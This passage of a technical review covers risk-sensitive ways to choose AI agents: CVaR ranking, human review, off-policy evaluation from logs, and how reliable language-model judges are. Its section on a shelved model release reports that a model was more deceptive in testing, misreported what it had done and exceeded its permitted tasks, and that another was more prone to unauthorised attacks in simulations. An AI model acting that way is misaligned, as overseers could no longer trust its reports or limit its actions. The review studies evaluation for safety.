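| CVaR, worst tenth | 6.45 | 9.50 | 14.55 | 1.4% |
| Single worst run | 6.61 | 9.62 | 14.32 | 1.3% |

Ranking by CVaR, the average loss over the worst runs, reduced tail losses by about 5% without worsening the average. Ranking by the single worst run reduced the largest loss a little further but gave a worse average. Narrowing the tail to the worst twentieth of runs gave a higher loss both on average (6.57) and in the worst tenth (9.56). On larger problems than those used in the search, CVaR still did better, with 2.0% of runs failing compared with 3.5%.

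It is uncertain how much ranking by the worst run worsens average performance, because the average loss in the first row is given as 6.47, but the results for the separate tasks imply 6.57. The loss figures also seem to leave out failed runs. A program that crashed or ran out of time was supposed to receive a loss of 25, but the largest losses are far below that even though every ranking produced some failures. The failure rate is therefore separate evidence, and it supports the same conclusion as the loss figures.

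When Cui and Niu kept the CVaR ranking and raised the penalty for a failed run from 20 to 30, the failure rate fell from 1.7% to 1.3%. But they didn't try a higher penalty when ranking by average, so their results don't show whether that ranking, with a better-chosen penalty, would have done as well as CVaR.

### Improving the tail without losing average profit

A controller that isn't yet making good use of its information may be able to improve its worst outcomes without worsening its average. The preprint *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) studies a battery used to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. At each step, the controller receives a set of possible future prices, groups them into a tree with up to six branches, and plans for all the branches at once. It carries out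 the first action and then plans again. Its objective is a weighted sum of expected cost and CVaR.

The researchers kept that objective and changed only how the controller builds the tree. Standard methods try to represent the price forecasts accurately. The new one learns from the profit that the battery goes on to make. They tested each method on 200 simulated price histories:

| | Average profit, 10 forecasts | Worst tenth, 10 forecasts | Average profit, 300 forecasts | Worst tenth, 300 forecasts |
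|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tree | 1,434 | 524 | 1,638 | 678 |
| Backward reduction (standard) | 1,315 | 427 | 1,644 | 654 |
| Forward selection (standard) | 1,295 | 431 | 1,467 | 629 |
| One average forecast, no tree | 1,235 | 278 | 1,615 | 585 |

With few forecasts, the learned tree did better on both average profit and the worst tenth of outcomes. With many forecasts, its average profit was about the same as the best alternative's, and its worst tenth was still slightly better. It used only about two of its six branches on average, so it mostly planned for a single future and branched when that helped. Forward selection did better than the learned tree on the worst twentieth of outcomes at two of the seven forecast sizes, but its average profit was much lower.

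Pavirani and colleagues call their work preliminary. The prices were synthetic, the forecasts came from the same process as the prices, and the worst tenth contains only 20 histories. All the methods also shared the same risk-averse objective, so the study doesn't measure how much risk aversion lowers average performance.

In all these experiments, the developers could change the program or controller. An evaluator choosing from a fixed list of frozen agents can't, so picking an agent for its tail can't raise the true mean above the highest already on the list. How much average performance the evaluator gives up depends on which agents are available. In StepCOPS, the exchange was 3.8 points of average score for 15.5 points at the 10% quantile.

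### Adding human review

An evaluator who dislikes every option on the frontier can sometimes add a better one by having a person review some of an agent's actions. Take the version of A whose failures all occur on the 5% of requests that ask it to delete records. Suppose a person reviews every deletion and corrects 90% of the failures, and each review takes 10 points off the score for that request. The failure probability falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, the same as B's. The mean is then about 98.5 and the worst-1% CVaR about −15, so reviewed A beats B on both. This works only because the evaluator knows that A's failures all occur on deletion requests.

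READY, the framework from Chatrath and colleagues, treats this as a choice with a floor. For each agent, it looks for the cheapest way of sharing work with people that reaches a target reliability. The evaluator can add a limit on the CVaR of the harm. If the agent handles a fraction c of cases alone and gets a fraction a of them right, and reviewers get a fraction h of the rest right, then:

- reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

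At the 76% target in the hospital-records study, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases, even though the two were almost equally accurate overall. GPT-5.4 needed more reviews because its stated confidence was worse at identifying its own mistakes. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.4 was right on about 78% of the cases it kept and Sonnet 5 on about 84%.

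These figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the study didn't measure. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculated how often reviewers would have to be right for each agent to qualify. The minimum was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5, so the choice of Sonnet 5 depends less on the assumption.

Chatrath and colleagues point out that comparisons at a single target are noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy on the development cases, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Qwen had no usable threshold near the target, so it overshot to a reliability of 87.4%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values and qualified only when a person reviewed every case. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9%, and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because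 its lower confidence limit was 72.5%.

The study counted every wrong verdict equally and set no limit on tail risk. It shows how to use human work to improve average reliability, but an evaluator worried about rare disasters would have to add a separate limit on them.

### Refusing a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. During testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

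Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. She said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

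A bar like this is a floor, because better performance elsewhere didn't make up for missing it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations that the original report didn't name. Without failure rates or numbers of runs, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how far the model fell short, whether the floor was sensible, or whether the evidence was strong.

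Abstention was also easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep offering it. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that the company gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision. But a developer who required only that each model be no worse than the last would accept whatever risk the last one had. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

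## Selecting from logged data or automatic scores

In every method so far, the evaluator runs the candidates and observes the results. A hospital can't try five insulin-dosing policies on its patients to see which has the worst tail, but it may have records of the doses given under its current policy and how the patients did. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Researchers call the policy that produced the logs the behaviour policy.

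### Reweighting another policy's logs

The basic tool is again importance sampling, now applied to actions instead of scenarios. If the candidate would take a logged action more often than the behaviour policy did, runs with that action count for more. The weight of a run multiplies these ratios over all its steps:

- w = the product over steps of (candidate's probability of the logged action) / (behaviour policy's probability of it)

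Most research used such weights to estimate the average return. In 2021, two groups independently used them to estimate the whole return distribution: Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, and Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*. With n logged runs, the estimated probability that the candidate returns x or less is:

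- F(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of all runs that returned x or less

The quantile and CVaR then follow from F. Suppose a support agent handles requests to delete records. The current agent deletes immediately 20% of the time and otherwise asks the user to confirm. A candidate would delete immediately 60% of the time. A logged run with an immediate deletion gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a run where the agent asks for confirmation gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

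| What the log shows | Return | Runs | Weight | Share under the current agent | Estimated share under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted at once, failed | −2,000 | 4 | 3 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Asked first | 80 | 800 | 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| Deleted at once, succeeded | 100 | 196 | 3 | 19.6% | 58.8% |

The 1% quantile is 80 for the current agent and −2,000 for the candidate. The worst-5% CVaR falls from −86 to −419. This comparison did not require running the candidate, but the estimate depends on only four logged failures.

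Here too, the evaluator has to count only some of the runs tied at the quantile. Chandak and colleagues' formula for CVaR adds up the weighted returns of all runs at or below the quantile and divides by α. For this candidate at 5%, that gives 160, which is higher than any return in the log.

#### Adding a model of the outcomes

Huang and colleagues study single decisions, such as the choice of a treatment. They reduce the noise by adding a model that predicts how likely each action is to return x or less. The estimate starts from the model's prediction for the candidate and uses the weighted data only to correct the model's errors. If the log records the right action probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is bad, and a good model makes it more precise. The model is likely to help least with rare failures, because it has few examples of them to learn from.

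They prove that the error in F shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If returns span a range of D, an error of e in F shifts CVaR by at most D × e/α. With returns from −2,000 to 100 and α = 1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in F could shift CVaR by up to 210. The guarantee doesn't cover the quantile, which can jump from 100 to −2,000 when the estimated failure probability rises from just below 1% to just above it.

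#### A guaranteed limit from logs

Chandak and colleagues also compute a lower limit on CVaR for runs with many steps:

1. Choose several return levels and calculate a confidence interval for F at each.
2. Join the intervals into a band around the whole curve, using the fact that F never decreases as x rises.
3. Find the curve inside the band that puts the most probability on low returns, and calculate its CVaR.

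A single band gives valid bounds on a policy's mean, quantiles and CVaR at once. An evaluator with several candidates needs a band for each and has to divide the permitted error δ among the bands. In simulations that included diabetes treatment and online recommendations, the bounds on CVaR needed more data than those on the median to become tight.

The band can also allow for a difference between the logs and deployment. If the evaluator assumes that the true F in deployment differs from the F in the logs by at most ε at any return, they widen the band by ε. Even a small ε can greatly loosen the bounds on tail measures. With an allowance of one percentage point, the entire worst 1% of runs could have the lowest possible return, so the band would give no useful lower bound on the worst-1% CVaR.

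Researchers are still looking for more efficient estimators. The preprint *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate all the quantiles together, and reports that this needs no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the average alone.

### Why long runs leave little evidence

Weighted runs carry less information than the same number of ordinary ones. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

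- effective runs = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the deletion example, this is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the 1,000 logged runs are worth roughly 500 runs of the candidate.

If each run contains several such decisions, and both agents make each one independently with the same probabilities as before, the effective number of runs halves with every decision. A log of 1,000 runs is equivalent to about 31 runs with five decisions per run, and to about one with ten. With 20 decisions per run, even a million logged runs are equivalent to only about one. A typical run of 20 decisions contains four immediate deletions and 16 questions, so its weight is 3⁴ × 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.001, and a few unusual runs with enormous weights determine the estimate.

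Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of their estimates grows exponentially with the length of a run. It grows much more slowly when the candidate resembles the behaviour policy. If the candidate deletes immediately 22% of the time and the behaviour policy 20%, a log of 1,000 runs has an effective sample size of about 950 after 20 decisions and about 780 after 100. Logs are therefore best suited to testing small changes to an agent already in use.

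Language-model agents have this problem in an extreme form, because they make a choice with every word they write.

### Actions that the logs never contain

No amount of logged data helps if the behaviour policy never takes an action that the candidate would take. Shihab and colleagues prove this with a one-step example. The behaviour policy always takes the first of two actions and gets a reward of 0. The candidate would always take the second, which gives a reward of +1 in one possible world and −1 in another. Both worlds produce the same logs, so any method that uses only the logs must give the same answer in both. Any floor it guarantees for the candidate's reward therefore can't be above −1, the worst possible reward. If rewards have no known minimum, no finite floor can be guaranteed.

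The weights can reveal part of this problem, because they should average about 1. Suppose the current agent never deletes immediately, and the candidate would do so in 5% of runs. Every logged run then has a weight of 0.95, and the missing 0.05 is the share of the candidate's runs that the log doesn't cover. If any of those runs could be a disaster, the log gives no useful lower bound on how well the candidate does in its worst 5% of runs, or in any smaller tail.

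Rare actions cause nearly the same problem. If the current agent deletes immediately in one run out of 10,000, a log of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no immediate deletion. Dividing by the total weight, a common way to stabilize the estimate, would hide the shortfall.

Adding some randomness to the behaviour policy before collecting logs would help, but an operator may have good reasons never to try a dangerous action. In that case, the evaluator needs a simulator, a supervised trial or knowledge of how the action works.

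### When choosing is as hard as estimating

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, 2026) shows with a short argument that, in the worst case, an evaluator has to estimate each candidate's return even if they only need to pick the best one.

Choosing between two policies from logs can require a great deal of data, because a reliable method for choosing can also be used to estimate a policy's value, and researchers had already proved that estimation can require a great deal. Suppose a policy's average return lies between 0 and 100. An evaluator uses the method to choose between the policy and an artificial alternative that always returns 50. If the method picks the policy, the evaluator raises the alternative to 75; if not, they lower it to 25. Seven such comparisons narrow the policy's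 value to within one point.

In the worst case, selection requires at least on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² logged runs, where A is the number of possible actions at each step, H is the number of steps and ε is the permitted error. For two actions and 21 steps, A^(H−1) alone is more than a million. Some cases are much easier. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even when their returns are hard to estimate.

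These results concern average returns, but choosing by CVaR can be just as hard. If any such problem occurs in only 1% of runs and every other run gets the highest possible return, the worst-1% CVaR equals the average return in the original problem. Only one logged run in 100 then provides information about it.

#### When the logs are good enough

Selection can be efficient if the logs cover the situations every candidate would encounter and the actions it would take. A standard method in that case is fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains a network to predict the total future reward after each action and uses the predictions to score the candidates. FQE also requires a network flexible enough to represent the true values.

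Another approach checks whether each candidate's predictions are consistent. The value an agent predicts now should equal the next reward plus the value it predicts afterwards, and the average squared mismatch is called the Bellman error. IBES, a selection method from Liu and colleagues, picks the candidate with the smallest estimated error. It needs logs that also cover the best possible policy, and at least one candidate whose predictions are nearly optimal. Otherwise it can reject a perfect agent. For example, multiplying all of an agent's correct predictions by 100 makes the Bellman error huge without changing which action the agent prefers.

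On simple control problems with good data coverage, both methods could choose well. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose among them gave the most consistent results. On logs from two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, neither method nor their combination consistently beat a random choice. In a separate comparison of 90 policies, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and true performance was 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout (1 is a perfect ranking). Researchers had built these logs as a benchmark for learning from past data, not to make selection difficult.

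### Ranking by the worst plausible worlds

When logs are consistent with several versions of the environment, an evaluator can use a Bayesian posterior to assign each version a probability, then simulate every candidate in many of them. Exploitation versus Caution, a method of this kind, chooses the candidate that scores best on a risk measure over the posterior instead of the one with the best average.

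Suppose the logs leave a 90% chance that a new shortcut is safe. A bold candidate that uses the shortcut would average 100 if it is safe and −200 if it isn't, while a cautious candidate would average 60 either way. The bold one has the higher expected return, 70, but it averages −200 in the worst 10% of plausible worlds, so the cautious one scores better on the risk measure. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives a similar example, in which averaging over the possible worlds hides a permanently bad outcome in some of them.

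A risk measure applied to an agent's average return in each plausible world can miss rare failures. If the agent fails in 0.5% of runs in every world, its average may hardly vary between worlds. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) instead combines the plausible worlds into one model and applies the risk measure to outcomes in that model, so the tail can include both bad worlds and unlucky runs. An evaluator can do something similar by simulating runs across the posterior and ranking them all together by return.

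The impossibility result also applies to the posterior. If an action never appears in the logs, the evaluator's beliefs about its effects come entirely from their starting assumptions and from whatever they assume it has in common with logged actions.

### Screening candidates before a live trial

Because estimates from logs are so uncertain, companies often use them only to choose a shortlist for a live trial. The trial itself can do harm if the shortlist contains bad policies. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore rate estimation methods by the shortlists they produce. Their measure is:

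- SharpeRatio@k = (best true average on the shortlist − the behaviour policy's average) / (standard deviation of the true averages on the shortlist)

Here k is the number of policies on the shortlist. Suppose the behaviour policy averages 10. One method shortlists policies with true averages of 18, 16 and 14, and another shortlists policies with true averages of 18, 9 and 3. Both shortlists include a policy that averages 18, but the first method's ratio is 4.9 and the second's is 1.3, because the second would expose users to two policies worse than the behaviour policy.

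Calculating SharpeRatio@k requires the true averages, so researchers can do it only in simulation or after a trial. Kiyohara and colleagues compared five estimation methods on seven simulated control tasks, with 10,000 logged runs and ten random seeds for each. With k = 5, the best method by SharpeRatio@k differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 combinations of task and seed, from the best by mean squared error in 42, and from the best by regret of the top choice in 59. No method was best on every task, so good results on one task are weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

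Disagreement doesn't show that the new measure is right, and the measure can rate a worse shortlist more highly. A shortlist of policies with true averages of 11, 11 and 10.9 gets a ratio of 21, while one with averages of 18, 16 and 14 gets 4.9. The measure also defines risk as variation between policies' averages, so a shortlist of policies with equally good averages would look safe even if each occasionally caused a disaster.

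### Certifying a score computed from logs

Shihab and colleagues tested exact COPS, which certifies a floor for every candidate and picks the candidate with the highest floor, on seven simulated robot-control tasks with 20 candidates each, for a total of 140 candidate–task pairs. For each candidate, they scored every logged run using a model of future rewards and importance weights capped at 10. The cap prevents a few runs from dominating but makes the score a biased stand-in for the real return. They used 500 runs per task for certification and a tail level of 10%.

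To see how the choices really performed, they ran the policies in the simulator. These are averages over the seven tasks:

| Rule for choosing | Average return | 10% quantile of return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated average | 3,997 | 2,490 |
| Highest certified floor | 3,638 | 3,293 |
| Highest estimated average among candidates above a set floor | 3,891 | 3,186 |

Choosing by the highest floor lowered the average return by about 9%. Requiring only a minimum floor recovered 70% of that loss and kept 87% of the improvement in the quantile.

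Some of these figures are inconsistent if the standard deviations describe variation between runs. On one task, the rule that maximises the estimated average chose policies with a reported average return of 4,820, a worst-10% CVaR of 2,800 and a standard deviation of 412. Returns with that average and CVaR must have a standard deviation of at least 673. Four other tasks have the same problem. Shihab and colleagues caution that the comparison lacks paired confidence intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

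#### The gap between the score and the return

A floor on the score is also a floor on the return only if the return's lower tail is at least as good as the score's. The real return's 10% quantile was at least as high as the score's in 76.4% of the 140 pairs. In the other 33 pairs, a valid floor on the score could still be too high for the return. Using a more pessimistic score raised the share from 76.4% to 93.6%.

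All seven policies chosen for having the highest floor had returns above their scores' quantiles, by 201 points on average. This is weak reassurance, because the selection may have favoured policies with large gaps. In a separate test with very noisy simulated dynamics, the real quantile was 131 points below the score's quantile for the capped score, and 22 points below it for an alternative that estimates the return's quantile directly.

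#### When logged runs are not independent

The certificate also assumes independent runs. With independent complete runs, all 20 floors were valid in 95.7% of repeated tests, close to the 95% target. When the researchers instead cut the data into consecutive chunks, that share fell to 91.8% with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring chunks and to 83.9% with a correlation of 0.6. Using independent blocks brought it back to 95.1%.

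When the log is the only source of data, complete runs set aside for certification can't be used for training. Setting aside 500 runs reduced the training data by a third on average and lowered the candidates' average return by 2.1%.

### Automatic judges

A language model that grades an agent's answers creates the same gap between score and outcome, since a StepCOPS certificate covers only the score. To carry the certificate over to real quality, measured on the same scale, the evaluator has to assume:

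- α quantile of the judge's score ≤ α quantile of the real quality

This would hold if the judge never rated an answer above its real quality. Shihab and colleagues also prove a version that allows some overrating. If the score exceeds the real quality by more than η points in at most a fraction ζ of runs, then the α quantile of the quality is at least the (α − ζ) quantile of the score, minus η.

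If a judge overrates at most 2% of answers by more than five points, an evaluator can get a floor on the 10% quantile of true quality by subtracting five from the 8% quantile of the judge's scores. The same judge provides no floor on the 1% quantile, because the overrated 2% could contain every bad answer. Certifying against rare failures this way therefore requires a judge that seriously overrates answers less often than those failures occur.

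#### How often the judges were wrong

In the study of 24 language-model configurations, Shihab and colleagues combined three judges by taking the median score and subtracting a fifth of the difference between the highest and lowest. Scores of 90, 85 and 30 would give 85 − 12 = 73, so disagreement lowers the result. They compared the judgements with failure labels from the benchmarks themselves:

| Judge | False passes |
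|---|---|
| Single judges | 8.7% to 11.0% |
| Median of three | 6.6% |
| Median with the penalty for disagreement | 5.3% |

The effect of the 5.3% depends on what it is a share of. If the jury passes 5.3% of real failures, it would lower policy A's measured failure probability only from 0.5% to about 0.47%. If 5.3% of all answers are false passes, that rate is about ten times A's failure probability, so the jury couldn't certify an agent like A. Even in the first case, the error could change a comparison if the jury misses one candidate's failures more often than another's.

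The choice of judges mattered somewhat. Leaving out one of the three lowered the selected candidate's 10% quantile by at most 1.2 points, but the selected candidate matched the full jury's choice only 81% to 88% of the time. Two other judges that had no part in the selection gave similar results. Language models can make the same mistakes, though, so this agreement doesn't establish that the scores are right.

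#### Sensitivity to wording

The researchers also changed the wording or format of answers while trying to keep the meaning the same. They counted how often a score moved by more than 20 points out of 100:

| Change to the answer | One of the judges | Three-judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased refusal | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Added apology at the start | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Extra padding | 13.8% | 6.1% |
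| Different formatting only | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Other language models checked that the meaning hadn't changed, so some of the change in scores may reflect real differences. But the pattern is still worrying for anyone choosing between agents, because an agent that apologises more could score differently without being any safer.

Some independent evidence points to the same weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which preceded the audit, concludes that language models used as safety evaluators are not robust to such superficial features. The human scorer in Broadwater and Broadwater's study also disagreed with the automatic judge fairly often, though not necessarily for this reason.

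#### What human checks can add

People can measure how often a judge passes a real failure by checking a random sample of runs. If they sample uniformly, this saves no work in certifying the agent. To show with 95% confidence that false passes make up less than 0.5% of runs, they need to check 598 runs and find no false passes, as many runs as they would need to certify the agent without the judge.

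A judge can still save work by ranking candidates on the selection split and flagging suspicious runs for people to check. The evaluator can check a larger share of the flagged runs and reweight the results, as in importance sampling. Disagreement between judges is one reason to flag a run. In Shihab and colleagues' audit, the judges' scores differed by more than 25 points on 12.4% of answers. The error rate was 18.7% on those answers and 6.2% on the rest. About 70% of all errors therefore occurred where the judges roughly agreed, so people would still have to check a good share of those answers.
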